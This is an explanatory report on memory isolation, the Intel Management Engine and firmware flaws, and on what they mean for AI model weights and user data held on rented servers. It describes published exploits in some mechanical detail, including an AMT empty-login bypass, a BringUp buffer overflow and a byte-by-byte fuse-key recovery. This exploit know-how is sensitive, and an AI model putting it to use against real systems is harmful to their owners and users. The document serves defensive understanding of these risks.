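# Firmware and Processor Backdoors, the Intel Management Engine, and Memory Isolation for AI Workloads

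## How computers isolate memory, and what runs beneath the operating system

Memory isolation is the set of hardware and software mechanisms that stop one program from reading or changing another's memory. The operating system decides which parts of memory each program may use, and the processor enforces that decision on every access. Other code, which the machine's owner seldom sees, runs beneath the operating system. Firmware, the software on a chip or board that starts and manages hardware, runs before the operating system starts, and some of it keeps running alongside it. Intel chipsets also contain the Management Engine (ME), a separate processor with its own firmware. The CPU itself relies on microcode, an updatable layer of low-level instructions that defines how some machine instructions behave. All of these can affect memory in ways that the operating system cannot check.

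The question has become more pressing as valuable data has moved onto other people's hardware. A company that runs an AI model on rented servers puts the model, its users' questions and its encryption keys into the memory of a machine that somebody else owns and administers.

### Virtual addresses and page tables

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses in the memory chips before each access. It translates memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 KB each. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a set of page tables for each program that map its virtual pages to physical pages. Two programs can therefore use the same virtual address and get different bytes, and a program cannot address a physical page that is missing from its tables.

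Intel's processor manual describes the procedure. In the common 64-bit mode, a virtual address has 48 usable bits, and a processor register holds the physical address of the first table. The top 9 bits of the virtual address pick one of that table's 512 entries. The entry points to a second table, where the next 9 bits pick an entry, and so on through four tables. The last entry gives the physical page, and the remaining 12 bits give the position of the byte within it (4 × 9 + 12 = 48). Entries also contain permissions that specify whether user programs or only the kernel may access the page, whether writes are allowed, and whether the processor may run the page's contents as code. If an entry is missing or forbids the access, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel. This event, called a page fault, is often harmless. The kernel may have moved the page to disk,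 in which case it fetches the page and restarts the instruction.

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each with its own "guest" operating system, and a hypervisor divides the memory among them. The guest kernel still writes page tables, but the processor treats the addresses in them as "guest-physical" and translates them to real addresses through a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls. The guest's page tables also sit at guest-physical addresses, so the processor has to translate their locations too. A full translation involves five guest-physical addresses (four tables and the final page), each of which takes four lookups in the hypervisor's tables. Including the four guest entries, the processor may make up to 24 memory reads before the one the program requested.

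Processors avoid most of that work by caching finished translations. After the kernel changes a table entry, a core may keep using the old translation until software invalidates it. Intel's manual therefore warns against reusing a freed page for another purpose until every affected core has discarded the old translation.

### Devices, DMA and the IOMMU

Page tables limit which memory software running on the CPU cores can access. Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors can reach memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the cores and page tables. Unless other hardware restricts it, a device can read or overwrite any physical page it can address.

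The IOMMU checks memory accesses made by this route. According to Intel's specification for its version, VT-d, each DMA request carries a 16-bit number that identifies the device. The IOMMU uses the number to find the device's "domain", an isolated environment with its own share of physical memory. It then uses that domain's page tables to determine whether the access is allowed and which physical address it goes to. An operating system can use this to confine each device to its own driver's buffers. A hypervisor can give a whole device, such as a graphics processor, to one virtual machine and limit it to that machine's memory. The hardware also lets an accelerator share a program's virtual address space, so the two can exchange data structures freely.

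None of this works until software fills in the tables, and the operating system needs information from the firmware to do that. According to *Linux IOMMU Support*, a guide in the Linux kernel's documentation, the firmware's ACPI tables list the remapping units in a machine and the devices each one controls. The boot firmware also keeps control of some devices, such as a USB controller that imitates an old-style keyboard. If the firmware described the hardware falsely, a device could be left with more access than the operating system intended.

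### One memory read, step by step

Suppose that a program in a virtual machine reads a single number from an AI model.

1. The program executes a load instruction with a virtual address.
2. The processor looks the address up in the guest's page tables. If the page belongs to the guest kernel or to another program, the lookup fails and the guest kernel takes over.
3. The processor translates the resulting guest-physical address through the hypervisor's tables. If the hypervisor has not given this guest such a page, the lookup fails and the hypervisor takes over.
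4. The processor fetches the number from the physical address, or from a cache that already holds a copy.

If a graphics processor fetches the same number by DMA, the IOMMU performs the lookup instead, using the tables for that device.

Each of these checks relies on a table, so whoever can write to the table controls the result. A guest kernel can give itself access to any page of its own programs. A hypervisor can do the same with any page of any guest, and Intel's VT-d specification puts the hypervisor in control of memory management for both the processor and devices. Page tables therefore protect programs from each other and the kernel from programs, but they don't protect a program from a hostile kernel or hypervisor. Confidential virtual machines are meant to close that gap by having the processor encrypt a guest's memory and shield it from the host.

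### Privilege rings, real and informal

Code's privilege level, or ring, determines what it may do. Intel's manual defines four rings, from ring 0 (most privileged) to ring 3 (least). Most systems use only two, running the kernel in ring 0 and user programs in ring 3. A program that attempts something reserved for ring 0 triggers an exception, and the kernel takes over.

Security researchers have extended the numbering downwards.

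| Label | What runs there | How it reaches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ring 3 | User programs | Through page tables that the kernel writes |
| Ring 0 | Kernel and drivers | Writes the page tables; inside a virtual machine, the hypervisor's tables limit it |
| "Ring -1" | Hypervisor | Writes the second-level tables and those of the IOMMU |
| "Ring -2" | System Management Mode (SMM) | Runs on the CPU, with access to the memory of kernel and hypervisor |
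| "Ring -3" | Management Engine | Uses DMA from a separate processor, subject to restrictions |

The negative ring numbers are a convention. The processor stores the current ring in two bits, so the only possible values are 0 to 3. A hypervisor uses a separate processor mode, rather than a lower ring, to restrict the guest, including the guest's ring 0. For example, according to Intel's volume on virtualization, a hypervisor can have the processor suspend the guest and hand it control when the guest kernel tries to discard a cached translation.

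The labels "-2" and "-3" come from people who studied attacks. SMM is a CPU mode in which firmware code interrupts the operating system and is invisible to it. *A Quest To The Core* (Rutkowska, 2009), a talk at an Intel security conference, justified the label "-2" for SMM by arguing that SMM code can read all system memory and interrupt even the hypervisor. Two months earlier, *Introducing Ring -3 Rootkits* (Tereshkin and Wojtczuk, 2009) had applied "-3" to the Management Engine, which has its own processor and memory and a link to the network card.

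Rutkowska's talk also shows why these numbers are not a reliable scale of privilege. Her team ran its own code on the Management Engine ("ring -3") and tried it against Xen, a widely used hypervisor ("ring -1"). The code could not get into the hypervisor's memory in Xen 3.3 and later, which protected that memory with VT-d. However, the Management Engine could still force a reboot from a disk image of the attacker's choosing, which could infect Xen before the hypervisor switched on VT-d.

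Kovah and Kallenberg, in *Advanced x86*, a training course on boot firmware, call the negative levels "non-real-rings". They add a few of their own, such as -1.5 and -2.25, and say that "-3" no longer holds on modern chips. *Intel AMT. Stealth Breakthrough*, a 2017 research paper, keeps the label and ranks the Management Engine above SMM. A single ordering probably cannot describe both, because SMM is a mode of the main CPU and the Management Engine is a separate computer. What either can reach depends on the chipset generation and on how earlier software configured the IOMMU.

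### From power-on to the operating system

On a current Intel machine, the Management Engine starts before the main CPU and can run while the main CPU has no power. Its first code is stored in read-only memory on the chip (Goryachy, 2017, *How To Hack A Turned Off Computer*). Servers usually also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration that runs whenever the machine is plugged in.

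The CPU then runs the boot firmware, which follows the UEFI standard on modern machines and is called BIOS on older ones. It is stored on a flash chip on the motherboard, along with the Management Engine's updatable firmware. The boot firmware sets up memory and devices, installs the SMM code and locks it against later changes, then reads a boot loader from disk. The boot loader loads the kernel or hypervisor, which starts the applications.

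Each boot stage loads the next into memory and can change it before handing over control. Kovah and Kallenberg describe how a corrupted BIOS infects the loader, the loader infects the kernel, and the kernel tampers with the applications. They cite the Mebromi malware, which appeared in China in 2011, as a real case. On a cloud server, the same kind of attack can reach every virtual machine through the hypervisor. A kernel started this way would struggle to detect the tampering, because an earlier stage could have altered the code for any check it runs.

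Boot firmware has to set the locks that stop software from rewriting the flash chip, so a flaw that takes effect before they are set is especially serious. Rutkowska described one in the code that displayed the manufacturer's logo on Intel boards. A malformed picture let the team run its own code while the flash chip was still writable, and so replace the firmware without touching the machine.

Manufacturers respond by making each stage either check a digital signature on the next stage or record a cryptographic hash of it, called a "measurement", for later inspection. Both methods need an unaltered first stage. That stage is part of the machine's trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold.

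### Vulnerability, feature, implant, backdoor

People tend to call any hidden power of firmware a backdoor, which runs together several things that need different evidence.

A vulnerability is a mistake, while a privileged feature works as its designers intended. The 2017 paper documents a vulnerability in AMT, Intel's remote administration product, which runs on the Management Engine. Because of a faulty comparison, AMT's login check accepted an empty response as correct. AMT's privileged features let an administrator restart a computer or take over its screen and keyboard, whatever operating system it runs. The same paper cites the PLATINUM malware, which used one of AMT's ordinary communication channels to avoid the infected machine's firewall, without needing a flaw in AMT.

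An implant, such as Mebromi, is code or hardware that an attacker adds to a machine without the owner's knowledge. Kovah and Kallenberg also mention documents leaked in December 2013, in which the US National Security Agency listed implants for BIOS and SMM. Attackers often need a vulnerability to install an implant, but the machine's maker may have had no part in creating the vulnerability or the implant.

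A backdoor is a means of access that someone added on purpose and hid from the owner. Intent and concealment are hard to determine by examining a chip or a program. The faulty login check in AMT would look the same whether a programmer made a mistake or followed an order. Showing that something is a backdoor therefore requires evidence of where the access came from and who knew about it, not just proof that access was possible. Even specialists use the word loosely. Rutkowska writes in her slides that AMT, if abused, offers "powerful backdoor capability", which by the definitions here describes a privileged feature open to misuse.

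### What an AI workload keeps in memory

The largest item is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. Anyone who copies the weights has most of what they need to run the model without paying to train it.

Memory also holds users' prompts, including any private or commercial material they have typed or attached, and the model's answers. While generating text, a language model caches its attention state, the intermediate results for the text so far, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. Because this cache is derived from the conversation, someone who steals it may be able to recover parts of the conversation. Training adds gradients, the adjustments calculated from each batch of training data, which can also reveal something about that data.

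An operator who stores the weights encrypted has to decrypt them before use, so at some point the decryption key is in memory too. A typical key is 32 bytes long. An attacker who already has the encrypted file only needs to read those 32 bytes, which is far less work than copying 140 GB out of a running machine and much less likely to attract attention.

Model weights commonly pass from disk through main memory into an accelerator's memory, usually by DMA, so both the page tables and the IOMMU matter to their safety.

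### The attackers

How much protection a mechanism gives depends on where the attacker starts.

- A remote intruder has only a network connection, and needs a software flaw or a stolen password to get further.
- A malicious tenant rents a virtual machine on the same server as the victim. This attacker controls everything inside one guest and tries to get past the hypervisor, or to learn something through the hardware that the guests share.
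- A malicious host operator administers the server and controls its hypervisor and often its firmware. It may be the cloud company itself or a single dishonest employee. On an ordinary server this attacker can read any guest's memory at will.
- A person with physical access can open the case, attach devices, rewrite the flash chip or place a circuit board between a memory module and its slot.
- A dishonest manufacturer can build a backdoor into the chip or sign harmful firmware. Signature checks are no help here, because the manufacturer holds the signing key.

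One person can hold several of these positions, and attackers move between them. A data-centre technician may have both an administrator's password and physical access to the servers. A remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor gains the host operator's powers, so a defence against dishonest cloud companies can also be useful on a server whose operator is honest.

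## What the Intel Management Engine is and which memory it can reach

The Management Engine (ME) is part of the chipset, the chip that links an Intel processor to disks, USB ports and the network. Intel now calls the ME the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME) and the server edition of its firmware Server Platform Services (SPS).

The Management Engine was originally meant for remote administration. In *Intel ME*, a 2017 talk at the 34C3 hacker conference, Skochinsky and Corna trace it to 2005, when Intel put a small processor into a network chip to run AMT. Intel moved that processor into the chipset the next year and kept giving it jobs that had little to do with remote administration, such as controlling fans and setting clock speeds. In 2015, Intel introduced an x86 processor core and a new operating system with version 11, and it built the following versions on the same design.

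### Hardware, firmware and jobs

The ME's core descends from the 486, a desktop processor of the 1990s, and has its own page tables and privilege rings. Its working memory is only 512 to 1,920 KB, according to *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022), Intel's description of versions 14 to 16. This is SRAM, fast memory inside the chipset that software on the main CPU cannot read. *Intel Management Engine Deep Dive*, by Bosch, who reverse-engineered version 11, also lists 128 KB of mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents Intel fixes when it makes the chip. A cryptographic unit encrypts data, checks signatures and uses DMA engines to copy data. The ME also has links to the host's main memory, Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and it exchanges commands with software on the main CPU through a message channel.

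The ME's updatable firmware is stored on the same SPI flash chip as the boot firmware. It contains an operating system derived from MINIX, built around a microkernel, which is a kernel that does only basic tasks such as dividing up memory and passing messages. Only the microkernel runs in ring 0 of the ME's processor, while drivers and applications run in ring 3. The microkernel keeps them out of each other's memory, much as an ordinary kernel does on the main CPU.

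Intel digitally signs every version of the firmware. The firmware image includes the public key for checking the signature, and the mask ROM contains a hash of that key, so an attacker can't simply swap in another key and re-sign the firmware. Intel keeps the matching private keys in a secured facility and changes them with each major generation.

Gehler and colleagues divide the ME's jobs into three groups. First, it starts the platform by configuring the chipset and loading firmware into other parts of it. Second, it provides security services. Boot Guard lets a computer's manufacturer restrict the machine to boot firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and the ME supplies the policy for that check. Platform Trust Technology emulates a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores disk encryption keys and measurements of the software that has started. Third, the ME handles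 copy protection for films.

The ME's remaining job is to run AMT, which works even when a PC is switched off, as long as it has power and a network connection. Intel doesn't support AMT on consumer PCs or servers, but most of those machines still have an ME.

### How it starts

The ME releases the main CPU partway through its own start-up.

1. The ME's processor runs the code in its mask ROM. This code sets up the hardware, derives the keys, copies the first piece of updatable firmware into SRAM and checks Intel's signature on it.
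2. That first piece, the ROM Boot Extension, acts as a boot loader. It loads a patch for the power management controller, a separate microcontroller without which the main CPU cannot start properly. Then it loads and checks the microkernel.
3. A module called BringUp prepares the main CPU. In Bosch's reconstruction of version 11, it loads the Boot Guard settings, sets up the clocks, has the power controller switch on the CPU, configures the chipset's internal connections and releases the CPU from reset.
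4. The CPU runs its microcode. If the manufacturer has enabled Boot Guard, an Intel-signed module then checks the boot firmware. The boot firmware initialises main memory and notifies the ME that the memory is ready.
5. The ME loads and authenticates its remaining drivers, services and applications. It calculates an integrity check value for every 4 KB page of this code and saves the values in flash in encrypted form, which makes the next start faster.

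An Intel machine of this design cannot boot normally without at least part of the ME's firmware. Skochinsky and Corna found that most of version 11 can be removed, but four modules must stay, including the boot extension, the kernel and BringUp.

For years, BringUp had more privileges than it needed. An attacker who took it over could create new ME processes with any permissions. Starting with version 12, Intel removed BringUp's ability to create processes and its access to the root keys.

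### The key hierarchy

Signature checks keep foreign code off the ME, and a hierarchy of secret keys protects its data. The hierarchy depends on the chipset key, a random number that Intel generates for each chip and burns into one-time fuses at the factory. The key is 256 bits long on Comet Lake (version 14) and 512 bits on the next two generations. Before burning it in, Intel encrypts it with another key, called the fuse encryption key. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, an article by hardware researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, reports that all chips of one generation share the same fuse encryption key.

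The encryption protects against someone who opens a chip and reads its fuses under an electron microscope, because the fuses hold only the encrypted key. The cryptographic unit itself makes the fuse encryption key from a 384-bit value wired into the hardware and a 128-bit value supplied by the ROM. It keeps this key in a store whose slots the ME's code can use but is not supposed to be able to read.

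At each start the ROM copies the encrypted fuses into SRAM and locks them until the next reset. It has the cryptographic unit decrypt the chipset key, derives a set of working keys from it, and erases both the chipset key and the fuse encryption key before any updatable firmware runs. A bug in the updatable firmware should therefore expose only derived keys, such as these:

| Derived key | Use |
|---|---|
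| Intel root key | Protects the data that the ME saves in flash |
| IVB root key | Protects the integrity check values for firmware pages |
| Memory guard key | Protects attestation keys while they are in SRAM |
| Suspend key | Protects the ME's saved state while it sleeps |
| Provisioning key | Lets repaired firmware obtain a new attestation key from Intel (up to version 14) |

Some derived keys also depend on the security version number (SVN), a counter that Intel raises when it fixes a security flaw in a trusted component. Repaired firmware gets new keys, and the old, vulnerable firmware cannot calculate them. The repaired firmware still has to read data saved under the old keys, however, and Intel's solution from version 16 is a chain of one-way calculations. If F is a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and K is the starting secret, the key for SVN n is

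key(n) = F applied to K (65 − n) times.

The allowed values of n range from 1 to 64. Firmware with SVN 3 receives the result of applying F 62 times. It can apply F once more to get the key for SVN 2, and again to get the key for SVN 1. The key for SVN 4 takes only 61 applications, so the firmware would have to invert F to get it.

This repair works only while the chipset key stays secret. Anyone who has the key can calculate the derived keys for every SVN, past or future, and Intel cannot change the fuses in a chip it has already sold. Positive Technologies recovered the fuse encryption keys of two low-power processor generations, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

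### Which memory it can reach

According to Skochinsky and Corna, the ME can read and write the host's main memory through a DMA engine. They say the hardware blocks its access to "some sensitive memory areas", namely those belonging to SMM and those protected by VT-d, Intel's IOMMU. They base their conclusions on public documents and reverse engineering, and warn that some may be wrong.

Some of this access is routine, because the ME's firmware doesn't fit in its SRAM and the overflow goes into main memory. On Comet Lake machines, the boot firmware reserves between 8 and 32 MB for it. Gehler and colleagues treat this memory as untrusted because the boot firmware controls it. The ME encrypts each page with a random key, generated at every start, before moving it there, and checks the page for changes when reading it back. On an ordinary machine, the ME gives the host's own data no equivalent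 protection.

Bosch found the wider route in an address translation table in version 11. The table maps ranges of the ME's addresses onto the chipset's main internal connection. One entry covers the borrowed memory. Bosch's slides label another entry, 32 MB in size, "Host DRAM!" That window is small compared with a large model's weights, but if firmware can move it, it can cover all of memory one piece at a time. Bosch said that the table was not fully understood and that most of its settings were hardcoded, so the window's size does not establish a limit on the ME's reach.

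VT-d limits the ME's access to memory when software uses it. In a white paper on a flaw in the ME, Intel (2020) states that a properly configured VT-d stops even a compromised ME from making rogue DMA accesses to system memory. VT-d can refuse the ME's requests because they carry a device number, like those of any other device on the PCI bus. Rutkowska's failed attempt to access Xen's memory from the ME is consistent with this.

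The ME is kept out of the host's memory only when VT-d is properly configured. Intel (2026) announces in its release notes for the M50FCP family of server boards that the boot firmware now enables VT-d by default. In the same notes, Intel tells customers still on Windows 2019 to avoid crashes by either switching off VT-d and a related processor feature or limiting physical addresses to 46 bits. An administrator who takes the first option removes the barrier between the ME and the host's memory. Enabling VT-d in the boot firmware isn't enough, because VT-d's tables also have to exclude the ME.

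The ME is also already running when the boot firmware initialises main memory, and the hypervisor sets up its VT-d tables only later, so code in the ME could act in between. That code could also avoid DMA altogether. According to Intel's white paper, a compromised ME could cause Boot Guard to fail, which would let unauthorised boot firmware corrupt the software that loads after it. The attacker would then read memory through the main CPU, a route that VT-d does not cover.

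Positive Technologies write that the ME has "unrestricted access to memory and hardware containing user data". This is from the introduction to their article on keys, and the experiments in the article concern the keys rather than the host's memory. The description is reasonable for a machine without VT-d, or for the early part of start-up, but it is too broad for a running machine whose hypervisor has configured VT-d against the ME. The company has better evidence for access to hardware other than memory. Skochinsky and Corna believed that the ME had no direct access to the host's other hardware, but Positive Technologies describe ME firmware on a later generation, Rocket Lake, communicating with the power management unit inside the main processor over a separate internal network.

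*Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, Hasarfaty and Moyal's talk for Intel at the 2019 Black Hat security conference, also describes a separate IOMMU inside the ME, which controls which outside devices may reach the ME's own SRAM. The talk is compatible with the claim that the ME has wide access to the host's memory, because this IOMMU governs access to the ME, not the ME's access to the host.

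The ME cannot read main memory while the computer sleeps or is switched off, even if the ME is running. Skochinsky and Corna explain that it then draws on a separate power supply and can use only its SRAM. On some machines, the ME shuts down too after a timeout.

Several points are not publicly documented. It is unclear from Bosch's table whether ME firmware can point the window at any address. Skochinsky and Corna report that the ME cannot reach SMM memory but do not describe the mechanism, so it is hard to know whether the block holds on every generation. The evidence is also old. Rutkowska tested hardware from 2009 or earlier, and Bosch analysed firmware from the 2015 generation. For newer chips, the main support for the VT-d limit is Intel's assurance, which is technically plausible but is not a published test.

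### What runs in AI servers

Many servers that host AI models use Intel's Xeon processors alongside their accelerators. Servers with Xeon Scalable processors up to the 5th generation have a separate chipset with an ME that runs SPS. SPS has no AMT, and the BMC handles remote administration instead. On older Xeon servers, SPS took part in start-up and Boot Guard, loaded firmware into other parts of the chipset, and ran Node Manager, which measures and limits the server's power use. Bosch's analysis of version 11 covered the C62x server chipsets as well as desktop ones, so its account of the ME's memory access probably applies to servers of that period.

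Intel's 2026 release notes list SPS version E5_06.01.04.215.0 in the May 2026 firmware package for later boards, which use 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors. The package also contains signed and encrypted firmware called S3M. It has a separate S3M image labelled for the 5th generation, which suggests that S3M belongs to the processor rather than the chipset. The notes give S3M's version but don't explain its function. The same package includes the software module for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, so a server can offer such machines while SPS is still running beneath them. Intel still maintains SPS. In an August chipset security advisory, Intel (2025) announced fixes for flaws across CSME, SPS and AMT.

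The next generation, Xeon 6, is harder to describe because its main server versions have no separate chipset, which is where the ME used to be. In *soc/intel/xeon_sp*, a contribution to the open-source boot firmware project coreboot, Intel engineers Liu, Chen and Li call Granite Rapids, one of the two main Xeon 6 designs, a "no-PCH" platform (PCH is Intel's abbreviation for the chipset). They use the same code for the other design, Sierra Forest. Coreboot's build guide lists the Intel components needed to start these processors: microcode, a description of the flash chip's layout, a platform boot policy and a package of initialisation code. The list includes no ME or SPS image.

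That omission suggests but doesn't prove that Intel has dropped the old firmware. Something still has to do the ME's start-up work, and Intel could have moved a similar engine into the processor, with its firmware inside one of the other components. These public sources are not enough to establish whether any ME-type firmware remains on Granite Rapids or Sierra Forest. The brand name doesn't settle the question either, because Intel also sells a small Xeon 6300 series made from desktop silicon. HotHardware's *Intel Launches New Xeon 6 Processors Optimized For AI At The Edge* recommends that series to small businesses that need SPS.

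Xeon 6 has another management component, the out-of-band management services module (OOB-MSM). "Out of band" means it works independently of the operating system. ASSET InterTech, a maker of hardware debugging tools, describes the module as a logic block that collects measurements from the hardware, and reports that 3rd generation Xeon Scalable servers already had one. Those servers also ran SPS, so the OOB-MSM in Xeon 6 is not evidence that it has replaced the ME.

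Intel (2025), in advisory INTEL-SA-01310, disclosed that the OOB-MSM in some Xeon 6 processors had insufficiently fine-grained access controls (CVE-2025-22839). An attacker who already had high privileges and a position on an adjacent network could use the flaw to gain further privileges. Intel employees found the flaw, and the company released microcode updates to fix it. Intel rated the flaw's severity as high (7.5 out of 10), partly because a successful attack could expose or alter data beyond the OOB-MSM. The advisory does not specify whether that data includes the memory of virtual machines.

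## Management Engine vulnerabilities and the dispute over whether it is a backdoor

Researchers first ran their own code on the Management Engine in 2009, and Intel was still patching it in 2026. Most of the published flaws help only an attacker who already controls the operating system or can open the machine's case, but a serious one in 2017 could be exploited with only a network connection.

### The 2009 rootkit

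On Intel's Q35 chipset, the ME used the top 16 MB of main memory for code and data that did not fit in its own memory, and the chipset blocked the main CPU from that range. Tereshkin and Wojtczuk changed the chipset's memory map so that the CPU could reach the same memory at a different address. They put their own code into pages that the ME had moved there, and the ME ran it after fetching the pages back. An attacker needed control of the host's kernel to change the map. The attack also worked with AMT turned off, because the ME still runs on these chipsets.

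The researchers reached the host's memory from the ME by using DMA through AMT's virtual CD-ROM drive, according to *Firmware Security Realizations*, an account of ME flaws by the firmware security company Eclypsium. Another researcher, Patrick Stewin, later built a keystroke logger that ran on the ME of the same chipset. It found the keyboard's data in main memory and copied it out by DMA, demonstrating in a laboratory that code running on the ME could steal data from the host.

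The original attack failed on the next chipset, the Q45, where Intel had added protections. Goryachy recounts that Intel also began encrypting the borrowed region and checking each page when it returned.

### Getting past AMT's login

In 2010 Vassilios Ververis found a weakness in AMT's "zero-touch" mode, which lets a company's server set up new computers over the network. The firmware accepted any valid certificate from a recognised seller as proof that the server was genuine. Ververis bought one for about 60 euros and could use it to take control of AMT on machines whose owners had never set AMT up. The mode stayed active even when AMT appeared to be off in the BIOS settings.

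The 2017 flaw, CVE-2017-5689, was worse because the attacker didn't need a certificate or a password. Its faulty comparison made AMT accept an empty login response. An attacker could exploit it over the network if the AMT port was open, or from the machine itself through a local service. It affected business computers made over most of a decade, though accounts differ on whether the earliest dated from 2008 or 2010. *Intel AMT. Stealth Breakthrough* reports that some Siemens industrial computers were also vulnerable, and that public tools for exploiting the flaw appeared immediately.

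A successful attacker gained the same access as an AMT administrator. AMT has no command for reading memory, so the attacker would have had to watch the screen, type commands or restart the computer from another disk image. Restarting would have exposed the disks but ended the programs whose memory the attacker might want. The danger to a running AI model was therefore indirect, although an attacker who controlled the keyboard and screen might not have needed to read memory.

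Computer manufacturers had to distribute the repaired firmware for their own models. In the meantime, Intel (2017) published a guide for network administrators on filtering and inspecting traffic to AMT's ports.

### Running code on the ME in 2017

Later that year, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies found a way to run code on version 11 of the ME itself. Intel's advisory INTEL-SA-00086 covers this flaw and related ones.

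The vulnerability was in BringUp, the module that prepares the main CPU. Intel signs BringUp's code, but BringUp also read an unsigned configuration file. It copied the file into a fixed-size buffer, and an oversized file overwrote the data next to it. The ME has a common defence against such overflows, a random value that a function checks before it returns. But the overflow also reached a pointer that controlled where the next piece of the file would be written, so the attackers could redirect that write before the check took place.

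The processor would not execute code from the overwritten area, so Ermolov and Goryachy chained together fragments of code already in BringUp. Because BringUp could start new processes and set their permissions, the pair could start one with whatever rights they wanted.

They used this access to switch on a debugging mode called "red unlock" and attach a debugger to the ME's processor. They could then read the memory of every ME process and of its kernel, and control all the devices inside the chipset. According to Goryachy, there are about 50 internal devices that only the ME can fully access. The flaw affected both PCs and servers, and the affected products included 6th to 8th generation Core processors and the first Xeon Scalable servers.

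An attacker first had to write to the ME's part of the flash chip. Anyone with physical access to the machine can do this with a programming device. Manufacturers should block software from writing there, but many failed to. A flaw in the boot firmware or "manufacturing mode", a factory setting that some manufacturers forgot to turn off, could also open the region. Researchers demonstrated the manufacturing mode route in 2018. In 2022, a writer for Eclypsium found one of their own computers still in that mode.

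A fully remote attack was possible only if AMT was active and the attacker had its password or could bypass the login. The attacker also had to get into the BIOS settings, which had to include an option for opening the ME's flash region. CVE-2017-5689 could let an attacker bypass the login, so a machine with both flaws unpatched was in much more danger than a machine with only one of them.

Intel learned of the flaw in June 2017 and announced fixes on 20 November. The update corrected BringUp, but the old firmware still had a valid Intel signature. The ROM checked the signature at start-up, not the version, so anyone who could write to the whole ME region could restore the old firmware and exploit it. The update helped against an attacker who could change only the configuration file, but did little against someone with a flash programmer. The security version number can prevent old firmware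 from getting the keys of newer firmware, but the old firmware still runs.

### Flaws that no update can repair

Nobody can rewrite the ME's mask ROM once the chip has left the factory. If a flaw is in the ROM, or in hardware the ROM depends on, an update can only block some of the ways to exploit it, and the flaw remains in every chip already sold.

CVE-2019-0090 is one such flaw. During start-up, while the ROM is running, a race condition briefly leaves a gap in the protection that the ME's own IOMMU gives its working memory. *Last barrier destroyed*, a PT SWARM article on ME keys by Positive Technologies' researchers, describes using this gap to copy the ROM from a Cannon Lake machine. The flaw could in principle also expose the encrypted fuses from which the ME derives its keys, but the timing was so unreliable that the researchers never built a working attack on them. In March 2020,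 Positive Technologies announced that the flaw affected all Intel chipsets then available except the 10th generation. Intel's updates made the flaw harder to exploit, and newer hardware removed it.

The researchers then found an easier way to read the fuses. CVE-2021-0146 affects Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, two families of low-power processors. These chips return their real fuse values only when debugging is locked. An attacker who has already unlocked debugging can change the chip's internal settings, but locking debugging again normally requires cutting the power, which erases the changes. PT SWARM disturbed the voltage of the circuit that controls the lock, so that the circuit reset to its locked state but the altered settings survived. The team could then read the real fuse values. They used the chip's own voltage regulator, with no external power supply and no changes to the circuit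 board.

Even then the fuses were encrypted, and the ME's code could not read the fuse encryption key directly. PT SWARM found that the code could, however, overwrite single bytes of the key after the hardware store had delivered it to a cryptographic unit. If you replace one byte with a guess and the unit still produces the same encrypted output, the guess was right. The key is 16 bytes long and each byte has 256 possible values, so finding all of it takes at most

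16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses,

compared with up to 2^128 for guessing the whole key at once.

The store has a secure mode that prevents such overwriting, but Intel's designers had not turned it on for this key. PT SWARM speculates that Intel bought the cryptographic hardware from an outside supplier and that its firmware developers misunderstood how secure mode worked. Intel says the fuse encryption key was never meant to protect the other keys from the ROM. PT SWARM replies that Intel's answer misses the larger risk, because every chip of a generation has the same fuse encryption key. The team published the keys for both families.

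An attacker still has to extract the fuse values from the target computer's chip, because they are unique to each chip. With both parts, the attacker can decrypt what the ME has saved in flash, including disk encryption keys stored in its emulated TPM, and can impersonate the chip in Intel's older remote attestation scheme. Intel no longer makes these processors, though many remain in embedded equipment. PT SWARM say that newer chips have the same weakness in the key store, but exploiting it would take a new way of running code on the ME. They report extracting the key only from the two low-power families, so their result does not show that the attack works on a Xeon server.

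### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Intel continues to find flaws in this firmware. After its chipset advisory of August 2025, Intel (2026) published another in February 2026 that reported flaws in the ME and AMT. It published two more in August 2026, one on AMT (Intel (2026), INTEL-SA-01427) and one on the ME and its server version, SPS (Intel (2026), INTEL-SA-01372).

| Advisory | Flaw and component | Access needed | Possible result |
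|---|---|---|---|
| SA-01280, August 2025 | CVE-2025-20037, ME | Privileged user on the machine | Further privileges |
| | CVE-2025-20067, ME and SPS | Privileged user on the machine | Data exposed through timing differences |
| | CVE-2025-22392, AMT | Privileged user over the network | Data exposed |
| SA-01315, February 2026 | CVE-2025-32008 and CVE-2025-20080, AMT | Network connection, no login | Denial of service |
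| | CVE-2025-27708, ME kernel | Privileged user on the machine | Data exposed |
| SA-01427, August 2026 | CVE-2026-20715, AMT | Network connection, no login | Denial of service |
| | CVE-2026-20708, AMT | Privileged user over the network | Data exposed |
| | CVE-2026-20734, AMT | Privileged user on the machine | Data exposed |
| SA-01372, August 2026 | CVE-2026-6726, ME and SPS | Privileged user on the machine | Forged TPM attestations |

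None of these flaws allows a login bypass like the one in 2017. An attacker without a login can at worst disrupt service, and the flaws that expose or alter data all require high privileges. This is more reassuring for the owner of an office PC than for a customer who rents a server, because the host operator already has those privileges and may be the person the customer wants to keep out. The advisories don't specify whether the exposed data could include the host's main memory or only data inside the ME.

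CVE-2026-6726 originated outside the ME. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) traces it to sample code that the Trusted Computing Group, the body behind the TPM standard, provides to manufacturers. AMD's firmware TPM has the same flaw. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that the code did not properly separate the slots that hold keys from those that hold unfinished hash calculations. A privileged attacker could exploit this to get a certificate for a false key, then use that key to sign reports that appear to come from a genuine TPM.

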